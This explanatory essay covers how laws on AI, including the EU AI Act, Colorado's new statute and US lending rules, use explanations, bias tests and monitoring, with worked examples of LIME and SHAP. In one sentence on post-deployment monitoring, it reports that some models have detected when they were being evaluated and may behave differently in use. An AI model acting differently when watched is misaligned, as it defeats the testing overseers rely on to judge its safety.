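# Interpretability, bias testing and performance monitoring as requirements in AI regulation

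## What does a regulator learn from an explanation, a bias test or a monitoring report?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help to decide who gets a loan, a job interview or extra medical care. Many of them are machine-learning models, programs that find patterns in past cases and use them to score new ones. Nobody writes the rules of such a model by hand, so a regulator cannot check it as it would a written lending policy. Laws on AI have therefore begun to require explanations of why a system produced a particular output, bias tests that measure how outputs or errors differ between groups of people, and monitoring reports on how well a system works after its release.

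Engineers used all of these tools before any law mentioned them, mostly to find mistakes in their own models. A regulator has a harder job because it must judge a company's system, often on evidence the company itself produced, and then decide whether to intervene.

A hypothetical lender uses a model to estimate how likely applicants are to repay a loan. Each year it scores 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. In group A, 800 would repay a loan if they got one, compared with 600 in group B. These shares, 80% and 60%, are the groups' base rates. The lender has only partial data on these rates because it learns about repayment only from the people it lends to.

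### Three tools and the questions they answer

An explanation is an account of why the system produced a particular output. If the lender turns down an applicant from group B, an explanation would identify what in her application lowered her score. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model turns inputs into outputs, either from its design or by studying its internal workings. Sometimes a person can follow the model from inputs to score. When nobody can, a separate method can still produce an explanation afterwards, called a post-hoc explanation. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) points out that people explain themselves this way too. A loan officer can give reasons for a refusal, but those reasons do not show how her brain arrived at it.

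NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines transparency as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it. A lender could publish every number inside a large model without helping its applicants understand it. The terms are also used inconsistently. Lipton uses "transparency" to mean an understanding of the mechanism, while NIST uses "interpretability" to refer to what an output means to its user. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) criticises the 2021 draft of the European Union's AI law for using transparency, explainability and interpretability interchangeably. A company required to be "transparent" could reasonably be unsure whether it must give the public documents or a simpler model.

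An accurate explanation of a model can still mislead a regulator about the world. Lipton gives the example of credit scores from FICO, a US scoring company that chose a simple model partly for its interpretability. One of the model's inputs is the borrower's debt ratio, which borrowers can improve by asking for higher credit limits and spending as before. This does nothing for their ability to repay. An explanation that named the debt ratio would describe the model correctly, but a regulator would be wrong to treat it as a finding about the borrower's finances.

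A bias test shows how different groups fare under a model. At the lender, it could compare the approval rates of groups A and B. It could also be limited to the people who would repay, 800 in one group and 600 in the other, and compare how many of them the model rejects. Either way, the result is a number. Whether it amounts to unlawful discrimination is a legal question, and the answer can change even if the number stays the same.

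This happened in US lending in 2026. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rules had long recognised disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral rule burdens a protected group more than others, whatever the intent. In April the agency finalised a rule ending its use under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reported. The change took effect on 21 July, and the agency now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to a law firm's summary, Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Two organisations sued over the rule on 29 October; *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) gives the plaintiffs' side. If the invented lender had the same gap in approval rates between groups in June and August of that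 year, the gap by itself would have counted as possible evidence of a violation under the agency's rules only in June.

Balanced predictions across demographic groups do not guarantee that a system is fair. NIST gives the example of a system that people with disabilities cannot use, even though its predictions are roughly balanced across groups.

A regulator learns from monitoring whether a system still works. For the lender, this means checking whether this year's approved applicants repay as often as the model predicted. Regulators call this post-market monitoring when it covers a system's performance after it has gone on the market. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three NIST workshops and 87 papers to explain why tests before release cannot replace monitoring. These tests mostly take place in controlled settings, which leave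 out much of what users do. Many AI systems also give different outputs to the same input, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so behaviour in a test may not match behaviour in use. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published on the OECD's AI site, relays a similar finding from the 2026 International AI Safety Report that evaluations often fail to anticipate real-world performance.

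Releasing a system can also change the conditions behind the patterns it learned. Lipton describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower-risk. This was correct in the records because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively, so a test on past records would not have shown an error. But if a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthma patients would have received less of the treatment that had kept them alive.

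Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, warn against using monitoring or compliance data to compare systems, which it was not designed for. For example, if two lenders report their default rates, the one with the lower rate may have a better model or just safer applicants.

### The five parts of a requirement

A legal duty to produce evidence achieves little if nobody can tell whether the system meets the standard. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) examined whether experts could verify each item in two checklists for governments that buy AI, one from Canada and one from the World Economic Forum. It assumed that enough qualified experts were available, so any failure had to lie in the requirement or in the state of the science. Monitoring a system is fairly easy when the metric is specified. It is harder to verify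 that a system gives a "meaningful explanation", as the checklists also require, because what makes an explanation meaningful may differ between a loan refusal and a medical error. The later journal version, *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems*, concludes that "a requirement that cannot be checked will not provide effective protection." A system is regulatable, in this sense, if its design allows someone to verify that it meets the rules.

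To see where a requirement stops being checkable, it helps to take one apart. Suppose a regulator orders the lender to treat groups A and B fairly. A working version of that order has five parts:

- the property wanted, which is fair treatment of the two groups;
- the measure that stands for it, say the impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by the rate of the most approved group;
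- the measurer, who might be the lender, a firm it hires or the regulator;
- the pass mark, say 0.8, the figure in a US rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule;
- the consequence of failure, for example a duty to correct the model before using it again.

Each part can break while the others hold.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, call fairness an essentially contested concept, one that people understand in several, sometimes conflicting, ways. They argue that many disputes over fairness formulas are really disputes over values, and that stating them as mathematics makes them inaccessible to the people the systems affect. A law that requires fairness without defining it leaves the choice of definition to the company. Teodorescu and colleagues fault the EU draft for warning against unfair bias without naming a metric. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*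 (2026) cites critics who doubt that anyone can measure compliance with the EU's AI Act, because there are no agreed benchmarks for bias and interpretability. That seems too strong, since a regulator can always pick a benchmark, but until one does, two companies can both report success while using different standards.

Jacobs and Wallach borrow two tests for measures from the social sciences. A measure is reliable if it gives similar results for similar inputs, and valid if it captures what it is meant to measure. Their example of poor reliability is a statistical model of teaching quality that scored a New York teacher with 26 years' experience at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

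Poor validity is harder to spot, because the numbers can look steady. US health programmes used models to find the patients with the greatest care needs, but many of those models predicted care costs instead. Equally ill patients have lower costs when they have less access to care. In one model that Obermeyer and colleagues examined, only 18% of the patients picked for extra help were Black, and Black and white patients with similar predicted costs differed in health. The problem was the choice of costs as the target, so checking how well the model predicted costs would not have revealed it.

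Accuracy can mislead in the same way when a company draws conclusions about character. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, describe an employer whose model predicts how long staff will stay. The model's accuracy does not justify treating a low forecast as a sign of poor diligence, because people also leave over working conditions or better offers. More data of the same kind would not show which explanation is right, since both fit the same records. Mukundan and colleagues accept that a measure can be valid. Diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, has a clinical definition and visible signs on the retina, so a model that detects it in photographs has a clear target. Deciding whether the model should guide treatment in a particular clinic requires further evidence.

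Mukundan and colleagues note that employers see job performance mainly for the people they hired. The lender likewise sees repayment only for the people it approved, so if the model wrongly rejects reliable borrowers in group B, the lender's records won't show the mistake.

A company that tests its own system usually has the best access to it and the strongest reason to want a good result. Participants in the NIST workshops asked how far anyone can trust internal compliance monitoring. An outside tester has less to gain from a pass but may see less of the system. Even within the industry, developers, hosts and providers each hold only part of the information needed for monitoring, according to earlier work cited by Rao and colleagues.

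Jacobs and Wallach argue that validity is always a matter of degree, but a legal threshold is all or nothing. An impact ratio of 0.79 fails the four-fifths rule and 0.81 passes it. With 1,000 applicants in each group, that difference amounts to at most 20 approvals in the less favoured group. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment, which is sensible advice for a company but of little use to an inspector who needs a fixed threshold. Monitoring often has no threshold at all. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that they needed agreed baselines, and then thresholds for how far a system may depart from them before someone must act.

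One participant found it unclear what the plan was once monitoring had detected an anomaly. Mukundan and colleagues want institutions to settle this in advance, and list some possible responses: permit a narrower use, gather more evidence, withdraw the claim, or reconsider the decisions already made. The last matters most to people the lender has already refused, because a rule that only requires a company to fix its model would leave those refusals in place.

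### Misses and false alarms

Even a requirement with all five parts in order depends on a tool that can miss a real fault or report one that isn't there. An explanation can leave out an input that drove the lender's decision, or cite one that the model ignored. A bias test can overlook a real disadvantage to group B, or mistake a chance fluctuation for one. Monitoring can miss a decline in performance, or send engineers to look for a problem that doesn't exist. How much a regulator learns from a result depends on how often the tool makes each kind of error.

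Suppose a regulator oversees 100 systems, 20 of which have a serious fault, and uses a test that misses half of the faulty systems and wrongly flags one in ten of the sound ones. The test flags 18 systems, 10 faulty and 8 sound, and clears 82, of which 10 are faulty. A flag therefore raises the chance that a system is faulty from 20% to about 56%. A clean result lowers it to about 12%, which is far from proof that the system is sound.

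A useless tool can seem excellent if only one kind of error is considered. *Who judges the judges?* (2026), a study of AI models that check other models for compliance, describes the extreme case of a checker that marks every response as compliant. It is perfectly consistent and never raises a false alarm, but it misses every violation. In the example above, it would leave the regulator at 20%, where it started.

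Shen and colleagues note that monitoring many metrics raises the risk of both false alarms and missed problems. If the lender tracks 20 independent metrics, and each has a 5% chance of triggering an alarm in a month when nothing is wrong, at least one alarm will sound in about 64% of such months. The lender can make every alarm less sensitive to bring that figure down to 5%, but it will then miss more real problems.

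False alarms are usually easier to count than misses, because somebody investigates the flag and finds nothing. To count misses, an evaluator needs cases where the truth is already known. *Who judges the judges?* introduces a set of 49 annotated examples for this purpose. Rao and colleagues report that outside the laboratory, true outcomes often arrive late, cost a lot to collect or never become available. A lender may wait years to learn whether a loan was a good one, and it will never learn how the loans it refused would have turned out.

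## Which laws require these tools now?

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires interpretable output, checks for bias and monitoring after release for many systems that make important decisions about people. Most of these duties don't apply yet, because a law that came into force six days before their start date of 2 August 2026 postponed them. In the United States, Colorado repealed the state law most similar to the EU's, and federal agencies weakened two sets of rules that had given lenders reasons to test and monitor their models.

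### What the AI Act requires

The Act sets its strictest requirements, short of a ban, for high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of how it is used or because it is part of a regulated product such as a medical device. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring and CV-sorting software as examples, so the hypothetical lender's model would count as high-risk. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops and markets a system, from the deployer, which uses it. A lender that built its own model would be both, but if it bought the model, most of the duties below would fall on the seller.

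Article 10 addresses bias mainly through requirements on data. The provider must examine its training, validation and testing data for biases that could endanger people, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. It must then take "appropriate" measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must also be "sufficiently representative" of the people the system will be used on. The lender would have to check whether its records contain enough borrowers from group B and whether its past refusals have skewed the data.

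The article doesn't name a measure of fairness, list the groups to compare or limit the difference between them. Article 9, on risk management, requires testing against metrics and thresholds set in advance, but the provider chooses them, so the lender could pick whichever measure made its model look fairest.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. In lending, this protects the loan officer who reads the score, while the applicant has to rely on a separate right to an explanation elsewhere in the Act. The provider's instructions must describe any features that help to explain the output "where applicable", and the system's performance for particular groups "when appropriate". A simple model that the officer can follow from start to finish might satisfy Article 13,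 and so might a complex one that comes with a list of the inputs that lowered each score. The article does not set a test for whether such a list matches what the model computed.

Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The article sets no minimum for how many of the model's mistakes overseers should catch or how much time they should have for each case. If the lender's officer can't tell why an applicant scored badly, she can reread the application but has little basis for deciding that the model got it wrong.

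Under Article 15, a system must maintain an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout its life. The provider chooses the metric and declares the result in the system's instructions. Of the lender's 2,000 applicants, 1,400 would repay, so a program that approved everybody would be right 70% of the time. The regulator would therefore learn almost nothing from a declared accuracy of 70%. The Act leaves better measures for later and requires the Commission to encourage work on benchmarks.

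Article 72, on post-market monitoring, requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, and to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The article doesn't specify which figures to track, how often to track them, or how large a change should lead to action.

Article 73 is more precise about timing. Providers must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it, within ten if someone has died, and within two if it has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so discriminatory refusals by the lender could qualify. Such discrimination is usually visible only across hundreds of refusals, so the lender won't find it unless its monitoring includes a bias test.

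Of the five parts of a requirement, the Act specifies the required properties and the consequences of failure, which include fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. It mostly leaves out the measure and the pass mark. The EU planned to supply much of this detail through harmonised standards, which are European technical standards. Companies that follow one are presumed to comply once the EU's Official Journal has cited it. One of these standards, the draft prEN 18283, deals with bias. Companies don't have to follow a harmonised standard, but without one each must decide what "sufficiently representative" means, and the regulator may disagree.

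### Why the EU postponed the duties

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, introduced the delay mainly because the standards were late and member states were slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the Act. Sources give different dates for the regulation because it passed through several stages. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states, followed on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and came into force on 27 July.

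Articles 10, 13, 14 and 15 now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for lending and hiring. For AI in regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The regulation also requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where existing product laws give equal protection, so that some of the Act's requirements can be lifted for those products.

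The argument for the delay is that companies would otherwise have had to build compliance systems before knowing what would count as compliance, and perhaps rebuild them once the standards appeared. The European Parliament and Council refer to a burden "heavier than expected" and a risk of significantly higher costs, but give no figures. The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready, and the Commission has only a general instruction to have supporting measures in place in time. If the standards are late again, companies will face the same problem in December 2027.

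The delay also disadvantages the people these systems assess, some of them well beyond 2027. A system already in use before the new date is exempt from the Act's high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The hypothetical lender could start using its model in November 2027 and never have to meet Article 10, as long as it didn't change the design significantly. That gives companies a reason to release systems early and avoid improving them. The regulation doesn't specify whether retraining the same model on newer loans would count as a significant change, which may be the most important question for a credit model.

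The postponement covers the part of the Act that defines high-risk systems and sets the requirements for them, but the monitoring duties in Articles 72 and 73 are in a later chapter and kept their original date of 2 August 2026. These duties are formally in force, but there seem to be no systems they apply to yet, because the rules that make a system high-risk have not started.

The original Act told the Commission to write a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. The regulation instead requires it to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first duties begin. The European Parliament and Council argue that this will let providers fit their monitoring to their own organisation. This flexibility is reasonable for a single company, but it will make plans harder to compare. For example, one lender might check defaults every month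 and another once a year, and both could claim to follow Article 72.

The regulation, however, gave companies more freedom to use sensitive personal data to test for bias. A lender can't compare approval rates by ethnicity unless it knows or can estimate its applicants' ethnicity, but EU data protection law restricts the use of special categories of data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. A new Article 4a extends this permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. Recital 9, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits, where a biased score could keep some groups from a service.

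The conditions are still strict. The company must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must restrict access, keep the data from other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. These are sensible privacy protections, but they make repeated testing harder. A lender that deletes its ethnicity data after fixing its model will have to collect them again to find out whether the fix lasted. The rule against access by other parties may also make it hard to bring in an outside auditor.

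Article 4a is already in force, so the lender may use sensitive data to look for bias more than a year before Article 10 requires it to look. Article 4a expressly creates no duty for the newly included companies to look for bias.

### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, was the closest American equivalent to the EU's law. It required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to assess each system's impact at least once a year, covering the risk of discrimination, the metrics used to evaluate the system and their monitoring after release. The law never took effect. Businesses objected to its broad risk-management duties and impact assessments, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM (2026). On 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement while a legal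 challenge continued (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The state's attorney general confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer, and a federal executive order against state AI laws added to the uncertainty, according to another law firm, Lowenstein Sandler (2026).

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which the governor signed on 14 May, replaces the state's earlier law. It covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about lending, jobs, housing, insurance, education, health care and public services. It drops the duty of care against discrimination and the impact assessments. The remaining provisions mostly require that the person affected be given information and a chance to have the decision reconsidered.

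Suppose the lender's model leads it to refuse an applicant from group B in February 2027. The law requires the lender to have already told her that it uses such a tool. Within 30 days of the refusal, it must describe the decision and the model's role in it in plain language. It must also tell her how to find out what kinds of personal data went into the decision and where the data came from. She can ask the lender to correct factual errors in her data, but the law doesn't require it to correct a score or a prediction.

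A description of the model's role, such as "a scoring model recommended refusal", can leave out the reasons for the outcome. The 2024 law would have required disclosure of the principal reasons for the decision. Federal credit law already requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal, so the change matters more to a rejected job applicant than to a rejected borrower. The attorney general must adopt rules on these disclosures by 1 January 2027, and the rules may require more detail.

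The applicant can also request a human review. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision, must consider the underlying evidence and must not simply defer to the model. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the model's output. This is the closest the law comes to requiring interpretability, because a lender that can't identify those factors can't give them to a reviewer. But the lender has to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which the law doesn't define.

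The new law doesn't require the lender to test the model for bias or monitor it. A developer must give its customers instructions for monitoring, but the law doesn't require customers to do any. Discrimination remains illegal under older state laws, and complying with the new law is not a defence against a claim. Courts will divide liability between developer and deployer according to fault, and for most uses a contract can't shift it from one to the other.

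Those older laws are the best argument that Colorado gave up less than it seems. Supporters of the repeal can add that nobody was enforcing the 2024 law and that a court might have struck it down. But a rejected applicant who suspects discrimination needs evidence of how the model treats people like her. The 2024 law's impact assessments would have required companies to examine the risk of discrimination and record what they found. Under the new law, if a company never tests its model, her lawyer will have no results to request.

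Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the law's duties. In most cases he must first give a company 60 days to fix a violation, though a company can lose that chance if its violations are knowing or repeated. The 60-day requirement expires in 2030. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time job. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. In May 2026 a suit by the AI company x.AI was still pending and could have delayed that date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

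### Disparate impact in US lending

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) Regulation B gave lenders a reason to test for bias, although no CFPB rule ever ordered them to. The regulation carries out the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, and until July 2026 it recognised disparate impact, meaning that a neutral lending rule could break the law through its effects. A careful lender would therefore measure those effects before a regulator did. Ending disparate impact under Regulation B removed much of that incentive.

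The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) argues, mainly from the statute's wording, that the credit law doesn't cover disparate impact. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that a discrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the mindset behind them, and when that reading fits the law's purpose. The Court has found such language in the employment and housing laws. The credit statute forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics, and the bureau finds nothing in it about consequences. The old rule had relied on the statute's legislative history, including a 1976 Senate report stating that courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices. The bureau's view is that such a report can't make up for language missing from the statute.

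The bureau also had practical objections. It feared that some lenders would consider race or sex when designing their policies, to avoid unequal results, which is close to what the statute forbids. It thought others might avoid new or cheaper methods because they couldn't predict the effect on each group. Both concerns apply to AI models. For example, a lender that adjusts its model to narrow a gap between groups usually has to use group data to do it.

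Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Critics argued that the statute contains language about effects, that the Supreme Court has never required particular wording, and that regulators had accepted disparate impact for decades. Many also said that disparate impact matters more as lenders adopt AI, which seems to be their strongest practical point. Investigators looking for intent can examine what a lender's staff wrote and chose, but a model can put one group at a disadvantage through a combination of inputs that nobody selected for that purpose. Supporters of the proposal replied that deliberately using a stand-in for race, such as a postcode, remains illegal, but that rule doesn't cover a lender that never checked what its model was doing.

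Two lawsuits are under way. The National Fair Housing Alliance (2026) and three other plaintiffs filed the first on 27 May in Washington, D.C. Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, sell statistical testing for discrimination, so they have a commercial interest in the result as well as expertise. The legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the plaintiffs didn't ask the court to suspend the rule during the case and that the last written arguments are due on 12 January 2027. It predicts that the case will reach the Supreme Court, where the conservative majority may well side with the bureau. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau.

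The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October. In support, Rouzer cites findings that mortgage lenders refuse applicants of colour more often than white applicants regardless of credit score, income and loan size. But the rule changes least for mortgages, because the Supreme Court's 2015 decision allows disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The gap in protection is wider for car loans, credit cards and small business loans, which that Act generally doesn't cover.

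Lenders therefore have less reason to test for bias than they had in 2025. They also have some reason not to test, since a bad result could help a plaintiff suing under another law. A few commenters asked the CFPB to clarify whether lenders may still check their own compliance using statistical techniques such as proxy analysis, which estimates characteristics like race from other information.

### What bank regulators still expect

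US banks have been checking models for longer than most industries. From 2011 their main reference was SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter on model risk. On 17 April 2026 the Fed and two other bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new letter keeps the main parts of the old approach, in which a bank examines a model's design, compares its predictions with outcomes and monitors it in use.

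The regulators mention explainability only once, briefly. They say a bank should assess whether a model is conceptually sound, meaning that its design, assumptions and data make sense for its purpose. They suggest that for some models, using interpretability measures or a comparison with other models may be more practical than evaluating the underlying theory. A bank could therefore choose the comparison and not explain how the model produces its results.

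The letter gives more detail on checking a model's results. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with real-world outcomes. If errors persist beyond limits the bank has set, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or market conditions change. The bank decides how often to check, based on the model's importance and how quickly new data arrive. These expectations also apply to models bought from a vendor, even if the vendor won't disclose the code or the data.

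Bias testing doesn't follow from this framework. The letter defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. A lender that wrongly rejects reliable borrowers in group B loses some business, but its outcomes analysis can't include people it never lent to, and the definition of model risk leaves out the harm to them.

The letter sets no enforceable standards, and a bank that departs from it will not face supervisory criticism for that. Examiners can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or to "unsafe or unsound practices". The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, which would leave out a lender with 2,000 applicants a year. They defend the lighter approach by saying that models and banks differ, so a practice that suits one bank may be wrong for another. That is a good argument against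 prescribing a single method, but examiners could still judge each bank's method on its merits and criticise the bad ones, so it is a weaker argument for ruling out supervisory criticism.

The letter does not cover generative AI, which produces text and other content, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The regulators call them "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank to decide on suitable controls. For example, the guidance would cover an ordinary statistical model that a large bank used to score loan applications, but not a chatbot-style system that read each application and recommended a decision.

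## Can an explanation show why a system decided as it did?

An explanation can show why a system decided as it did if the model is simple enough for people to read. For a more complex model, the reasons come from a post-hoc explanation and depend partly on settings the company chooses. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act and Colorado's human review both rely on somebody knowing which factors led to an output. Neither sets a test of faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model computed.

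### Models that people can read

A scorecard adds and subtracts points for facts about a person. A short decision tree or rule list applies a few tests in a fixed order. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives examples from US criminal justice. One rule list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A scorecard for the same kind of prediction adds a point for each of several facts, such as being 18 to 24 on release, and subtracts one for being 40 or older. A total of 0 corresponds to a 26.9% risk of arrest and a total of 2 to 73.1%.

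Algorithms derived these models from data, although they look handmade. The algorithm behind the rule list minimises the sum of the share of training cases that the list gets wrong and a fixed penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, it adds a rule only if doing so cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point, which keeps the list short.

The hypothetical lender's model can be just as simple. Suppose it is a scorecard based on two faults in an application, low income and a late payment. It starts at 80, subtracts 20 for low income and 10 for a late payment, and subtracts another 20 if the applicant has both. An applicant with neither fault therefore scores 80, one with only low income scores 60, one with only a late payment scores 70, and one with both scores 30. An applicant could check her own score because these rules are the whole model.

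Even a type of model that people can normally interpret can be too large to follow. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that nobody can understand why a model made a prediction that depends on hundreds or thousands of inputs, even when every weight is visible.

### Fitting a simple model around one decision

Ribeiro and colleagues designed a method called LIME for models that nobody can read. It builds a local surrogate, a small model that imitates the large one only for cases similar to the one in question. For an applicant whom the lender refused, LIME would work like this:

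1. Make many altered copies of her application.
2. Score each copy with the lender's model.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are closest to the original.
4. Fit a linear model, limited to a few inputs, to the weighted scores.

The weights in the small model are the explanation. LIME chooses this model, g, by minimising L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). L measures how poorly g approximates the lender's model f on the altered copies, π sets how much each copy counts, and Ω penalises complexity in g.

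The choice of π changes the explanation for an applicant with both faults. If all four combinations of faults count equally, the best linear model subtracts 30 for low income and 20 for a late payment, and it misses each of the four true scores by 5 points. If LIME counts only her own application and the copies that remove a single fault, the figures become 40 and 30. A linear model can't separately represent the extra penalty for having both faults, so it spreads that penalty over the other numbers. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model may not be faithful to the original if the original is highly non-linear even near the case being explained. They suggest measuring and reporting how well the linear model fits, which would be useful for a regulator to ask for.

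LIME can still expose a fault that ordinary testing misses. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a program that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, with 94% accuracy on test data. The explanation for one post showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. An engineer can confirm a lead like this in the data, so the explanation doesn't have to be exact to be useful to her, but a rejected applicant can't check it that way.

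### Dividing the score among the inputs

The other leading method is SHAP, which *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases on a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It is a feature attribution method, which gives each input a number for its share in the output. SHAP starts from a baseline score and adds the applicant's details one at a time, recording how much each changes the score. Because the size of each change can depend on the order, SHAP averages the changes for each detail over every possible order.

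For an applicant with both faults, compared with one who has neither, there are two orders:

| Order | Effect of low income | Effect of late payment |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 80 to 60: −20 | 60 to 30: −30 |
| Late payment first | 70 to 30: −40 | 80 to 70: −10 |
| Average | −30 | −20 |

The two averages add up to −50, the whole difference between 80 and 30. The general formula for input i is:

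φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, n is the total number of inputs, and v(S) is the score when the method uses only the inputs in S. The first bracket is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. The second is the change in the score from adding i to S.

Lundberg and Lee showed that SHAP is the only method of dividing a score into shares that has all three of these properties: the shares add up to the difference between the score and the baseline, an absent input gets a share of zero, and an input's share can't fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. LIME's usual settings don't guarantee all three, so SHAP has the stronger mathematical justification.

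The formula gives a single answer only after someone has chosen a baseline. Suppose the lender compares the same applicant with someone who has a low income but no late payment, and so scores 60. Income now gets 0, because both people have the same income, and the late payment gets −30. Both sets of numbers are correct for the same model, applicant and formula, but the main reason for the low score has changed from income to the late payment. The lender could choose whichever baseline gave the more convenient reason without stating anything false. In practice the baseline is often the average score of a group of people, so the result depends on whether the lender averages over all its applicants or, say, only those it approved.

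The first answer, −30 and −20, also hides the scorecard's extra 20-point penalty for having both faults, because SHAP splits it equally between them. An applicant who received only those two numbers would not learn that each fault lowered her score more because she had the other.

Users of SHAP must also choose how to fill in the details it hasn't yet added. The interventional version draws them from the whole population, while the conditional version draws them from people who resemble the applicant in the details already added. If income varies with postcode, the conditional version can give postcode a share of the score even if the model never uses it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work showing that this version can give large shares to completely irrelevant inputs. An investigator who wants to know whether a model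 uses postcode as a stand-in for race therefore has to know which version produced the numbers.

Exact calculation also takes far more computation as the number of inputs grows. Two inputs have four combinations, but 20 have more than a million, so software usually estimates the shares. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives worked examples in which even exact SHAP scores mislead about which inputs matter, and argues that approximating them makes the problem worse.

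### What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have had to differ for the decision to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have received it on £45,000. The method searches for the smallest change that produces a different decision while every other input stays the same.

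If the hypothetical lender approved scores of 60 and above, the applicant with both faults would have two counterfactuals, because removing either fault would get her the loan. If the cut-off were 65, only a higher income would get her the loan. Her best course of action would therefore depend on the cut-off, but her SHAP values would be the same in both cases.

Counterfactuals are easy to verify because anyone who can run the model can change the income, leave the rest alone and see whether the decision changes. The lender also doesn't have to publish the model, which is part of the appeal for Wachter and colleagues. They want people to be able to contest a decision or get a different one next time, and they argue that neither requires explaining the model's internal logic.

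However, one decision can have many counterfactuals, and someone has to choose which to give. Wachter and colleagues often prefer a varied set to the single smallest change, which may involve something the person can't alter. They also don't claim that counterfactuals describe causes in the world. An applicant who changes jobs to earn £45,000 also shortens her time with her employer, which may count against her. Rudin adds that the smallest change differs from person to person. Paying off $1,000 of debt may be easy for one applicant and impossible for another, and the lender's data may not show which.

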